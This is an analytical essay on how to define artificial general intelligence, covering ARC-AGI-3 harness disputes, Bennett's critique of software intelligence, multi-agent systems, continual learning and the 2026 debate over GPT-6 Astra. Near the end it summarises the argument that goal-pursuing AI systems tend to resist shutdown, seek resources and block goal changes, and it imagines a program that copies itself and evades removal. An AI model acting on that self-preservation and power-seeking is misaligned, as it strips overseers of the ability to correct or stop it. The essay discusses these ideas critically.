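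OpenAI had argued for the other kind of harness five weeks before Astra's results came out, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its researchers looked into Sol's poor performance and found that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after each move. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, so Sol lost some of its past moves. When the researchers reran the public games with the reasoning preserved and old messages summarized instead of deleted, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced only about a sixth as much text. They estimate that the average human tester scored 48%.

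OpenAI trains its models to build on their earlier reasoning, and its products preserve that reasoning, so the official harness tested Sol under conditions it doesn't normally face. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but this is a good argument. ARC Prize compares models with people, and the people remembered their reasoning from one move to the next. ARC Prize can answer that the Standard harness lets a model write down whatever it needs, and that deciding what to remember is part of intelligence.

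Equal treatment can still favour some competitors, as giving every runner the same size of shoe would favour those whose feet fit it. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute of this kind, over whether ARC Prize had used an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered.

The harness may even affect which model comes first. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that by December Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on the Standard harness with 81.2%, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%. But in ARC Prize's *Results*, a list that doesn't label the harnesses, GPT-6.2 has 100% and Fable 5.2 has 97.72%. Faisal attributes the 100% to a provider adapter, and Fable's 97.72% presumably comes from one too. If these figures are right, we can't rank the two models on this test until we choose a harness.

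### The model alone

The model is in some ways the natural choice for the program. It is a definite list of numbers and instructions, one company trains it, and it stays the same when other companies build it into different products. We also want to know whether a better score comes from a better model, because a better model should help with many tasks, not only the one in the test.

A model without a harness can't play a game at all, because other software has to show it the grid, keep its notes and carry out its moves. TNW objects that "the thing that scored 99.9% is an assembled system", whereas OpenAI sells a model. This is true, but the 62.7% score also came from an assembled system. The Standard harness only makes the model's contribution easier to compare with that of other models.

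We can still say something about the model if we treat its intelligence as a capacity, meaning what it could do with suitable support. The Provider Adapter contains no instructions for winning the games, so Astra's score of 99.9% is good evidence of what its weights make possible. Sol scored only 38.3% with similar settings, which suggests that good memory settings aren't enough to make every model nearly perfect. The comparison is rough because Sol was tested on the public games and Astra on the hidden ones.

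We can't divide Astra's 99.9% score exactly between the model and the harness, because Astra needed both, just as a rectangle needs both length and width to have an area. We can ask how the score changes when we replace one and keep the other, but the answer depends on what we keep. For example, changing the harness had a much greater effect at the "low" setting than at "max".

### The model with its harness

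Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind recommend judging the whole system, including any tools built into it. Developers often don't disclose how their products work, and the parts may not be separable, so outsiders will find it increasingly impractical to isolate the model. Even if they could, the model's score wouldn't represent the product people use. Burnell and colleagues add that the human brain also has specialised modules, so modularity isn't unique to machines.

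They admit the drawback that a model's intelligence then depends on the harness somebody builds around it. This is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when somebody hands her a calculator. They recommend that human testers at least get the same tools as the AI.

The analogy between a model's tools and a person's calculator fits a search engine or an arithmetic program, because these do part of the task. It fits the Provider Adapter less well, because the adapter mostly preserves what the model has already produced, which is more like letting a person keep her memory than giving her a calculator. The analogy is also limited because a model does nothing without a harness, whereas a person can still think without a calculator.

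Treating the harness as part of the program also creates hard cases. ARC Prize released a harness that gets 100% on the public games by replaying moves that people made. Judged only by its score, the system is a perfect player, but it works like Block's lookup table, and the model inside it contributes nothing. Another harness might let a model email a human expert whenever it got stuck. If the expert counts as part of the system, even a simple program that forwards every question to a competent person is generally intelligent. We therefore have to treat people as part of the environment and give the program no credit for work they do during the test.

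Tools that the model makes itself are harder to classify. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run its own code. In a game set in a maze, Astra first wrote a program to find its way around, then added programs for combat and for predicting where patrols would move, and another to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together, since the human testers had no way to run code and no scratch pad. That is a sensible rule for comparing Astra with the testers, but Astra wrote these tools itself, which shows a good deal more ability than using ready-made ones.

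Who supplied the knowledge therefore matters more than whether it is stored in the weights or the harness. Engineers give the system prior knowledge whether they write a strategy for the games into a harness or train it into the model, and Chollet's measure would count that knowledge against the system. If the system works out the strategy during the test, it deserves the credit wherever it stores the result.

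Somebody who claims that a system is an AGI should also use the same harness for every task and fix it before choosing the tasks. Otherwise, engineers could supply the generality themselves by writing a new harness for each task. For example, the harness that took Opus 4.6 to 97.1% on one game left it at 0% on another. A general-purpose harness can meet this requirement. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that score for Anthropic's Opus 5 with an open-source harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. If the claim is right, and the same combination did equally well at everything else, neither Anthropic nor Strands would have built the AGI alone. This could matter a great deal in a contract that refers to AGI "developed by" one company.

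### Software and hardware together

Even a model with its harness can do nothing without a machine to run it. Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, argues that the idea of intelligent software is therefore flawed. He represents success as

f₃(f₂(f₁)).

- f₁ is the software.
- f₂ is the interpreter, the hardware that turns the software into behaviour.
- f₃ is the environment, including any body, in which the behaviour succeeds or fails.

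Suppose f₁ is a file containing the instructions 1, 1, 2 for moving a character in a game. One machine treats 1 as "right" and 2 as "jump", and the character clears a pit and wins. Another treats 1 as "left", and the same file sends the character into a wall. The outcome depends on f₂(f₁), the file as the machine interprets it, so Bennett concludes that a claim about the performance of f₁ alone is subjective.

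Bennett calls the mistake "computational dualism", after René Descartes's theory that the mind is a separate substance which moves the body through the pineal gland. He thinks AI researchers, who would reject that theory, have recreated it with a software mind that acts through a hardware body. In his view, software is only a configuration of hardware.

The obvious reply is that standard computers run the same program to the same effect. Programmers write in languages with published rules, and any machine that follows those rules will treat 1 as "right" if the rules require it. A chess program that always looks six moves ahead will choose the same moves on a laptop as in a data centre. We can then call the program good at chess and assume that a suitable machine is running it. Strictly, Bennett is correct that this is a claim about f₂(f₁). But leaving the machine unstated doesn't make the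 claim subjective or unsupported, just as we can say that wood burns without mentioning oxygen.

This reply has limits, mainly because what a program does can depend on how fast it runs. If the chess program keeps searching until its clock runs out, a faster chip will make it play better. A driving program that recognises a pedestrian in a tenth of a second on one machine may need two seconds on another, which is too late. Different chips can also round numbers slightly differently, and in a language model this occasionally changes the next word and everything after it. Claims about programs can still be made, but they should specify the speed and memory the program needs.

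Bennett supports his argument with Leike and Hutter's proof that AIXI's optimality depends on the reference machine. He explains why this dependence matters more for an agent that acts than for one that only predicts. A program that predicts a sequence of digits sees the next digit whatever it guesses, so a poor choice of reference machine can cause at most a fixed number of extra mistakes. An agent's actions affect what it observes, so an agent with bad starting assumptions may never take the action that would reveal the error.

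But the reference machine determines how much each environment counts towards the score and, in AIXI's case, what the agent expects at the start, while the hardware carries out the agent's instructions. In the earlier example, changing the reference machine reversed the ranking of the specialist and the generalist without changing how either behaved, whereas changing f₂ changes behaviour. Bennett calls his notation informal, and the step from AIXI to all software is an analogy, not part of Leike and Hutter's proof. Bennett adds the idea that we should judge the program together with whatever turns it into behaviour.

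To avoid dualism, Bennett treats the mind as part of its environment. When someone does a long sum with pen and paper, the pen and paper are part of her thinking. On this view, a person with a calculator forms a more capable system, so the consequence that troubles Burnell and colleagues is correct. Bennett describes a system by its inputs and outputs within an "abstraction layer", which he compares to a window onto the part of the environment where the thinking happens. A particular computer could be such a layer. Within a given layer, he argues, the best way to learn is to choose the policy that leaves the most possibilities open among those that fit the examples. This choice doesn't depend on the policy's written length, so it avoids the problem with Kolmogorov complexity.

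Bennett's approach still depends on some choices. He assumes that all tasks in the layer are equally likely, and different layers allow different tasks. He can reply that the layer is a physical fact about a machine, while a reference machine is a mathematical convention. That may help us compare two robots with fixed bodies, but it helps less with software that can run almost anywhere. A company may serve one chatbot from thousands of chips and move a conversation from one data centre to another between messages. If the intelligent thing is the software together with its particular hardware, the user is talking to a different one after the move without noticing. It seems more natural to say that the same program kept running in a different data centre.

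Bennett's formula is more useful when we apply it to harnesses. If f₁ is Astra's weights, the harness is part of what turns them into moves in the game, and changing the harness raised the score from 62.7% to 99.9%. Engineers have spent decades making different computers run a program the same way, but no such standard exists for harnesses. A claim about a model alone is therefore much less reliable than a claim about a complete piece of software.

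### A group of cooperating systems

General intelligence might also belong to a collection of AI systems, none of which is general. Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* describes this possibility, which he calls comprehensive AI services. He expected AI development to produce a growing range of services, such as translation, design and programming, each limited to certain tasks. Together they could do whatever people wanted, without any single agent having all these abilities or pursuing its own goals across them.

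This sounds like MIRI's Kludge AI, which joined many narrow programs without becoming general, but Drexler's services include the development of new services. If a hospital needed software to read a new type of scan, and no existing service could do it, other services would collect the data, then train and test a new one. The collection could therefore handle tasks nobody had prepared it for, which the Kludge AI couldn't do. The tools Astra wrote for the maze are a small example of the same process, although one model did all the developing.

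*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev et al., 2025) suggests that general ability may first appear in a less orderly system, a "patchwork" of agents with different skills and tools that communicate and delegate work to one another. An agent asked for a report on a company might hire one agent to find its accounts, another to extract the figures and a third to analyse them. The paper's main concern is safety, because a developer who tests each agent separately could miss what they can do together. It proposes that such agents trade in controlled markets with records, reputations and human oversight.

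We attribute abilities to groups of people as well as to individuals. A hospital can operate on a heart, negotiate with insurers and repair its own boilers, although no employee can do all three. Similarly, a patchwork system can be generally capable without containing an AGI.

Membership in a group can be hard to define. A hospital's payroll lists its staff, but agents in an open market may work together for two minutes and never do so again. If we count every AI system in the world as one group, that group could become AGI just by including enough narrow programs, even if none of them had ever communicated with each other. The plural "systems" in OpenAI's charter allows this reading.

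### Whether abilities add up

If one model drafts excellent contracts and another reads X-rays well, AI as a technology can do both, but no single system can unless something connects the models.

The connection between the two models can be simple when the tasks are separate. A dispatcher sends the contracts to one model and the X-rays to the other, and its main difficulty is telling them apart. Many real tasks require both abilities at once. To settle a claim for a back injury, the model drafting the agreement has to identify that it needs the X-ray, send the right query about it, use the answer correctly and detect any contradiction between the answer and the rest of the file. Neither model's own score measures how well the two work together.

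Errors in these exchanges add up quickly. Suppose a job needs 20 exchanges, each has a 95% chance of going right, and a single failure ruins the job. If the failures are independent, the group succeeds only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), however good its members are at their own work. But if another agent catches and corrects four-fifths of the failures, each exchange goes right 99% of the time and the group succeeds about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). We can't calculate either figure from the members' separate scores, so the only good evidence of how well the group performs is a test of its members working together.

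The same rule applies when the models come from the same company. OpenAI can't credit GPT-6 Astra with the proposed Navier–Stokes solution, because a different model produced it. It could credit a product that recognised hard mathematical problems, sent them to that other model and used the answers properly.

Such a product would be both a group and a single system. Burnell and colleagues mention that a system may call other AI systems, and a harness that does so is a kind of dispatcher. A fixed group of agents that runs without human help still counts as a program in the broad sense, because we could combine all their instructions into one finite set and run it on one large enough computer. An open market, whose members come and go as their owners decide, has no fixed set of instructions to combine. If general intelligence first appeared in such a market, it would belong to an economy of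 programs and the people who kept changing it, so no definition of AGI as a program would cover it.

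## Which characteristics the program must have

In *Cognitive Architecture Requirements for Achieving AGI*, Laird and Wray (2010) derived twelve requirements for the program's design from eight features of the tasks, environments and agents that matter for human-level intelligence. For example, an agent that exists for years in a changing world needs to keep learning. They proposed that the requirements are necessary for human-level intelligence, but assumed that a program could meet all twelve and still fall short of it.

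*Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) adopted the list with small changes. Its version includes a system of symbols, large bodies of varied knowledge, beliefs that don't depend on what the agent currently perceives, knowledge about its own thinking, and learning that continues while the agent works. It doesn't include consciousness. Adams and colleagues offer the list as a starting point and expect other research groups to write slightly different ones.

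We can test whether a characteristic is necessary by looking for a generally intelligent person who lacks it. One such person is enough to show that general intelligence can exist without it. However, that person may have needed the characteristic earlier in life to become intelligent, and a machine may need things that people can do without.

### Tasks the designers didn't foresee

Arbital's *Artificial General Intelligence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, defines AGI by the ability to learn a very wide variety of domains, including some "it had no inkling of when it was switched on". People have this ability. We learn to drive and do algebra, though evolution didn't prepare us for either. We can also combine knowledge from different fields. For example, someone who has seen a beehive and a beaver dam can imagine a dam with a honeycomb structure.

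The first requirement on Adams and colleagues' list is that new tasks don't require reprogramming, which they compare to performing brain surgery on a person before every new sort of task. IBM's Watson, which beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, didn't meet this requirement. To use its technology in insurance or a call centre, engineers would have had to reprogram much of it and get people to score the relevant data.

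A definition shouldn't require a program to apply every idea it has learned to new problems unprompted, because people often fail to do this. In 1980, the psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak told people about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads, then asked how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. Most people didn't think of aiming weak rays from several directions until they were given a hint that the story might help. But a person who could do only the tasks she had been taught would hardly be generally intelligent, so the program must have some ability to handle unforeseen tasks. A definition based on the work a program can do might omit this ability, since developers could in principle train the program separately for every job.

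### Learning after deployment

People disagree most about whether an AGI must keep learning after release, when developers normally stop changing a model's weights. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Continual Learning in Transition* that it must, because facts and tasks keep changing. Developers can't train a model in advance on next year's tax law or a future customer's habits. On this view, GPT-5 lacked an essential characteristic, because it scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

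Henry Molaison lost most of his ability to form lasting memories of facts and events in 1953, when he was 27 and a surgeon removed parts of his brain to treat his epilepsy. Researchers who worked with him for decades had to introduce themselves each time. But he could hold a conversation and do crosswords, and he did at least as well as the average person on intelligence tests. A person can therefore remain generally intelligent without storing new facts. Molaison had already learned language and much else before the operation, as a model does in training, so his case doesn't show that a mind could become intelligent without learning. He also needed care for the rest of his life and couldn't have trained for a new profession.

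Suppose a company tells its chatbot on Monday that travel expenses go in account 614. The chatbot can keep this information in three places:

- **Weights.** The developer trains the model further, which slightly changes many of its numbers. The result lasts and applies to every conversation. But each weight helps to store many things, so the training can damage other knowledge, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.
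- **Context.** This is the text that the model is currently working on. The model can use the account number immediately, but only until the conversation ends or becomes too long.
- **External memory.** The harness saves a note in a file and adds it to the context when it seems relevant. The note can last for years, but it helps only if the harness retrieves it at the right time.

A system that saves information to external memory has learned something even though its model hasn't changed. Spending longer on a single question doesn't count as learning in this sense because, as Hou and colleagues point out, it usually doesn't change the system.

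### Whether notes can replace changes to the weights

For short tasks, context can clearly be enough. GPT-6 Astra worked out nearly all the ARC-AGI-3 games while its weights stayed fixed.

External memory can also support learning over longer periods. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes Eko, an agent that learns by writing notes and revising them after new observations. Nobody gives it tasks, demonstrations or rewards. Eko loses a skill when the note describing the technique is gone, which is good evidence that the skill depended on the note. People can read and correct such notes, which is much harder to do with weights.

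But an agent that writes down a mistake may keep using it. For example, if the chatbot wrongly records the account number for travel expenses as 641, it will misfile every travel expense and might later treat those entries as confirmation that the number is right. Hou and colleagues consider such errors, which build up over a long task, one of the main unsolved problems.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods of learning on a small language model, Qwen3-8B. Two of them, GEPA and ACE, leave the weights alone and improve written instructions that the model reads before each task. Most of the others retrain the weights. The results depended on what the model had to learn:

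- **Unrelated skills.** The model learned to use tools, then to answer questions about finance, then biology. GEPA improved its finance results by almost 40%, but nearly all of the gain disappeared after the biology stage. Self-distillation, which retrains the weights while keeping the model close to its earlier answers, was the only method that finished at or above its starting level in all three.
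- **Changed facts.** The model had to learn facts that had changed on Wikipedia without losing others that hadn't. GEPA learned the changed facts best, but its score on the unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26 out of 1. Self-distillation did worse, as its score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15.
- **Weak patterns.** The model had to predict from companies' annual reports whether their shares would rise. With self-distillation, its accuracy on future years climbed to about 62%. With GEPA and ACE, its predictions for future years got worse, and GEPA's instructions turned into generic advice about financial analysis.

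The paper concludes that written instructions alone are insufficient in most of these settings, but acknowledges that larger models, or models that reason before they answer, might behave differently. The ranking probably also depends on the task, since the 2025 paper that introduced GEPA reported that it can outperform reinforcement learning, which trains the weights by rewarding good results. The test also required GEPA to carry everything forward in one set of instructions. A harness that saved the finance instructions separately and loaded them for finance questions would presumably have kept the gain.

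Retraining isn't reliable either. Hou and colleagues cite an experiment on models with up to seven billion weights, in which the larger models forgot more. Some forgetting may be less serious than it looks, because the model still has the knowledge but no longer applies it to the task.

Notes are least likely to be enough for skills that people can't put into words. Over several days, Molaison learned to trace a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror, although he never remembered practising. He could learn new skills but hardly any new facts. A model with fixed weights and a notebook has roughly the opposite problem. It can record any number of facts and written procedures, but it may hardly get better at recognising an unfamiliar accent, for instance.

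*Position* (2026) therefore proposes combining an external memory with occasional small changes to the model's weights. The memory would store new information quickly, and the weight changes would help the model generalise from what it had accumulated.

An AGI must be able to learn something after deployment, because nobody can do an unforeseen task without learning something about it along the way. This learning must last if the definition requires an AGI to hold a job for months, but not if it only requires an AGI to reason as well as Molaison did. Changing the weights is one way to learn, and current evidence doesn't settle whether keeping notes can replace it for every skill. Hou and colleagues believe, but have not shown experimentally, that memory and better harnesses will soon take general assistants about as far as they can go, while AGI will remain a considerable distance away.

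They also mention an argument that a model able to learn on the job might pool the lessons of all its copies and so, in effect, learn every job at once. This would make the model extremely valuable, but human-like breadth can't require it, because no human can do it.

### Long-term memory

Storing new memories is different from having old ones. *Cross-pollination among neuroscience, psychology and AI research yields a foundational understanding*, an Interalia Magazine article by three AI and cognitive science researchers, lists long-term memories for skills, experience and knowledge among the basic capabilities of the human mind. A person who lost all three would have no language and couldn't understand or answer a question.

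Losing only the memory of experiences damages intelligence much less. After a motorcycle accident in 1981, a Canadian named Kent Cochrane couldn't recall a single event from his own life, but he kept most of his general knowledge and could still play chess. A generally intelligent program therefore needs a lot of stored knowledge, but it doesn't need a record of its past to reason well. It also doesn't need separate stores like those in the human mind, since it could keep facts and skills together in its weights.

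### Planning and goals

Planning means choosing actions by considering their consequences. Many tasks require it. Someone organising a wedding, for example, has to book the hall before sending the invitations. Bennett, whose standard for AGI is a human scientist, requires both planning and the ability to balance gathering knowledge against using it.

In 1985, Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described an accountant, known as EVR, who had lost part of his frontal lobes in an operation to remove a tumour. He still did very well on intelligence tests, but he lost several jobs, went bankrupt and could spend hours deciding where to have dinner. His case suggests that working out a plan and living by it are separate abilities, and that short tests can miss the second. A program that couldn't plan at all would fail too many tasks to count as general, but a program that produces workable plans doesn't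 need a special component for planning.

A plan requires a goal, but someone else can supply it. Deutsch, however, thinks an AGI must choose its own goals freely. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* also distinguishes general systems from merely adaptive ones by whether they form their own goals. Subasioglu and Subasioglu require "core directives", which are lasting motives that shape how a system organises its knowledge, so that two systems with identical experiences but different directives would organise what they learned differently. Such directives might help a system decide what is worth learning when nobody tells it.

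A program does not need goals of its own to be general, since some people have almost no motives of their own and are still intelligent. Neurologists have described patients with damage to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, who sit for hours doing nothing unless somebody prompts them. When prompted, some of these patients can answer questions and do well on intelligence tests. The program does need to be able to find intermediate goals. If a user asks it to book a trip abroad, it should check whether her passport has expired without being told to.

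### A model of itself

A program that can't recognize its own limits may make up yesterday's football score instead of looking it up. In *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, a guide to a design for general-purpose agents, Laird (2022) argues that an agent needs a representation of itself and its capabilities to participate fully in a community and to reason about its own thinking.

People can be badly mistaken about themselves and still be intelligent in other ways. After a stroke, some people with a paralysed arm insist that they can move it, yet talk sensibly about other things. But someone who was wrong about all her abilities would fail at many jobs, because she would never know when to ask for help. A program therefore seems to need some knowledge of its own abilities to work reliably, but a rich sense of self has little to do with generality.

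### Improving itself

Learning is one form of self-improvement, but some people think a system should also be able to change its own design. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* criticizes large language models because they can't turn themselves into a decision tree, a series of simple questions leading to an answer, when that would suit the problem better. The model itself can't do this, but a system with the right harness can write a decision tree and run it.

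Laird and Wray originally required the program to keep a fixed structure for all tasks. Adams and colleagues later allowed dramatic changes in structure, as long as the program, not its programmer, made them.

No human can redesign her own brain, so general intelligence doesn't require the ability to redesign oneself. An AGI with the full range of human skills could still do AI research, and might help design its successor if its owners let it, but it could do so because of its breadth, so the definition doesn't need an extra condition.

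### A body and consciousness

Subasioglu and Subasioglu require a system to combine information from several senses, as a body does. One reason to think a body matters is that a child learns what "heavy" means by lifting things, while a program without a body has only read about it.

Christopher Nolan, an Irish writer with cerebral palsy, could control little more than his head and eyes from birth. He typed with a stick attached to his forehead and won the Whitbread Book of the Year award for 1987. A person can therefore become intelligent without controlling the rest of the body. But Nolan could see and hear, and Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, could feel, so neither case shows that a mind could develop without any senses. A program needs some way to receive information and act on it, such as a robot body or a text connection.

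We should be careful about inferring what a program needs from what people need. Musser reports that some people with brain damage lose the ability to speak or understand words but can still do maths, play chess and compose music. Blaise Agüera y Arcas argues that in language models, by contrast, linguistic and reasoning abilities can't be cleanly separated. If he is right, language may be essential to a particular type of program even though people can manage without it.

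Human cases don't help much in deciding whether the program must be conscious. People with blindsight, a condition caused by damage to the visual cortex, can point to objects they say they can't see. This shows that a person can do one task without being aware of what guides her, but we know of nobody who has the full range of human abilities and no consciousness. Consciousness is irrelevant to definitions based on performance. Subasioglu and Subasioglu care about internal processes, but they also leave consciousness out because nobody can measure it directly.

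### What two designs treat as essential

Researchers who try to build a complete mind have to decide which components it needs. John Laird and others have been developing Soar, a cognitive architecture, since the early 1980s. A cognitive architecture is a fixed set of memories and processes on which people can build agents for many tasks.

Suppose someone asks you to imagine the word WOW, turn it upside down and say when you last saw that person's sister. A Soar agent would do this as follows:

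- Its spatial-visual system rotates an image of the word, which now reads MOM.
- Its memory for facts supplies the name of its mother's sister.
- Its memory for experiences supplies the last time it saw her.
- Its memory for skills, which consists of rules, starts each of these steps, while working memory holds the results.

When the rules don't determine what to do next, Soar treats this as a new problem and reasons about it. It then saves the solution as a rule, so it doesn't have to repeat the reasoning.

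Yann LeCun published a different design in 2022, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta. Its central component is a world model, a neural network that predicts the results of the agent's possible actions. It predicts only what matters, such as whether the car in front will brake, and leaves out details such as the movement of leaves beside the road. The agent considers possible actions and chooses those it predicts will best meet its objectives.

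| Function | Soar | LeCun's design |
|---|---|---|
| Representing the world | Mostly symbols, plus images and spatial information | Patterns of numbers learned by neural networks |
| Predicting the results of actions | Rules, memories or mental images, if available | A learned world model |
| Goals | Part of working memory, with no fixed form | A built-in cost, like pain or hunger, and a learned estimate of future cost |
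| Memory | Separate stores for skills, facts and experiences | A short-term memory, with most knowledge in the networks |
| Making deliberate actions automatic | Saves solutions as rules | Trains a network to imitate the planner |

Both designs include perception, memory, planning, goals and a way to turn slow reasoning into fast habits. This overlap is only modest evidence that these features are necessary, because ideas about human psychology influenced both designs. Their differences are more informative. Laird and Wray's list requires symbols, which LeCun's design does without. LeCun's design centres on prediction, while Laird says Soar still can't learn to predict how its environment behaves. If each side claims its central component is indispensable, at least one must be wrong. It is safer to regard symbols and a separate world model as possible routes to AGI.

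Soar also shows why having the right components isn't enough. Laird rates it on 15 capabilities, giving a "yes" to eight, a "partial" to five and a "no" to two (a sense of self and a basic stock of common sense). Yet after 40 years of work on it, he feels that essential elements are still missing. One of his explanations is that researchers see a capability work on a few tasks and assume it will work on all of them. Another is that Soar agents can't get far in learning new things without close human guidance.

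### How the definitions treat each characteristic

In the table, "yes" means a definition or list mentions the characteristic or clearly requires it. "Indirectly" means a program without the characteristic would probably do worse by that definition.

| Characteristic | Legg and Hutter | Chollet | Hendrycks and colleagues | OpenAI's charter | Deutsch | Adams and colleagues (2012) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
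| Learning after deployment | Indirectly | Yes | Yes | Indirectly | Yes | Yes |
| Unforeseen tasks | Indirectly | Yes | Indirectly | Indirectly | Yes | Yes |
| Long-term memory | Indirectly | Indirectly | Yes | Indirectly | Indirectly | Yes |
| Planning | Indirectly | Indirectly | Yes | Indirectly | Indirectly | Yes |
| Goals of its own | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| A model of itself | No | No | No | Indirectly | Indirectly | Yes |
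| Changing its own design | No | No | No | No | No | Allowed |
| A body | No | No | No | Unclear | No | No |
| Consciousness | No | No | No | No | No | No |

The definitions agree most about the characteristics in the last three rows, which none of them clearly requires. OpenAI's charter doesn't mention physical work, so it is unclear whether the program needs a body. In the last column, the "yes" for a model of itself refers only to the program's knowledge about its own thinking.

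### The characteristics behind arguments about dangerous AI

Arbital places AGI under the heading "advanced agent properties", which covers abilities that would make it necessary to worry about whether a machine is "nice". The best-known argument for such worry, which Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom developed, relies on only some of the characteristics above:

1. A system pursues a goal.
2. It can predict the results of its actions and plan far ahead.
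3. Most goals are easier to achieve if the system keeps running, acquires money or computing power, and prevents people from changing its goal.
4. A sufficiently capable system will therefore tend to do these things, unless its goal gives it a reason not to.

The last step is the most disputed. A system with a small task to finish by five o'clock has much less reason to seek power than one whose goal is to make as much money as possible, and a system might not pursue any goal consistently enough for the argument to apply. The argument also assumes that the system has some information about itself, such as the fact that people can switch it off. But the system doesn't need a body or consciousness, and its goal can come from a user. Self-improvement matters mainly to a further argument, that such a system could become much more capable before people had time to respond.

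A system could be dangerous in this way without being an AGI. A program that could only break into computers, copy itself and plan how to avoid removal would be narrow, but it could still cause enormous damage.

Conversely, a program that answered any question as well as a specialist, then waited for the next one, could be an AGI under many definitions without pursuing any goal of its own. It would resemble the patients who do nothing until somebody prompts them. This wouldn't make it safe, because a user could ask it for help with a crime, or put it in a harness that gave it a goal and kept running it until it succeeded.

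Laws to prevent this kind of danger therefore shouldn't depend on generality alone. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill doesn't, but its definition of superintelligence requires broad human-level performance, so it still wouldn't cover the program that only breaks into computers.

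## How one system gets different verdicts

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Within days, OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive said that AGI had arrived, while several researchers denied it. Because both sides had the same published test results, much of their disagreement must come from something other than the evidence.

### The claims and the replies

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had already announced the arrival of AGI in a 2023 essay about the language models of that time. According to Musser, their reason was that these models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas thinks predicting the next word is special because doing it well takes grammar and a lot of knowledge about the world. He calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader ability. His definition therefore requires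 a system to do many kinds of things, but hardly requires it to do them well.

Joscha Bach, who worked on AGI before companies took up the term, objects that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the entire internet or use vast computing power on the simplest query. He would expect it to learn and reason much better than we do, despite having read far less. Like Chollet, Bach cares about efficiency, but he sets the standard above human level, unlike most definitions of AGI.

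Goertzel has been using Astra and says it only does things he could do himself, but faster. An AGI doesn't have to do anything a capable person can't, so this isn't an objection by itself. His more serious complaint is that Astra lacks a creative spark.

In February 2026, *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, in which Chen, Belkin and colleagues answer yes. Their standard is the flexible, general competence that Turing's imitation game was supposed to detect, and they cite an experiment from March 2025 in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of conversations. They assume that people have general intelligence and that it comes in degrees, so a system doesn't have to be perfect to have it. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that generally intelligent systems exist "by reasonable standards".

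Chen and colleagues accuse some sceptics of "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism" because, after each success, they predict failure at something slightly harder. The accusation is fair against anyone who changes the standard whenever a system meets it, but not against someone who published a demanding definition years ago and still uses it. A critic could also object to comparing people and models only by their outputs, because we know that engineers trained the models to predict text. But we can't tell from the training method which abilities it produced.

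Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, came closest to a usable standard in the spring, several months before Astra. He said he was "70 to 80% there" (R&D World, 2026) and expected AGI to remain uneven but be able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. He was vaguer at the launch in September. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He then welcomed reporters to the AGI era.

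Sources disagree about whether Brockman had a definition in mind. The AGI Society says that neither he nor Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, specified one. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) says Brockman used "systems generally smarter than humans", a phrase OpenAI has used but not the definition in its charter. Even that phrase would leave much unsettled. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney asks which humans the systems must be smarter than, at what, and with which tools.

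Huang has described AGI in several ways. In 2023 he meant software that could pass tests of normal human intelligence reasonably well, and he expected it within five years, according to HotNews.ro's *Inteligența artificială generală a sosit*. In March 2026 he said AGI already existed. R&D World reports that he meant an agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and that he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* (2026) reports that he called the milestone senseless on an earnings call in August. On September 6 he wrote that AGI had arrived with Astra, but he did not define the term.

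Nvidia sells chips to OpenAI and invested $30 billion in the company in February, so Huang had a financial reason to make the claim. The Next Web points out that this doesn't make the claim false.

Gary Marcus replied that Huang had provided neither a definition nor enough evidence. He estimated that Astra might meet one or two of the ten criteria he wrote with Miles Brundage, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada de la AGI* (2026). Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he was very confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

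Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026) uses a definition that the consultancy had published 13 months earlier. It says Astra meets that definition and has reached the first of four stages. The claim also covers Anthropic's Claude Fable, and for both models it depends on having the right harness.

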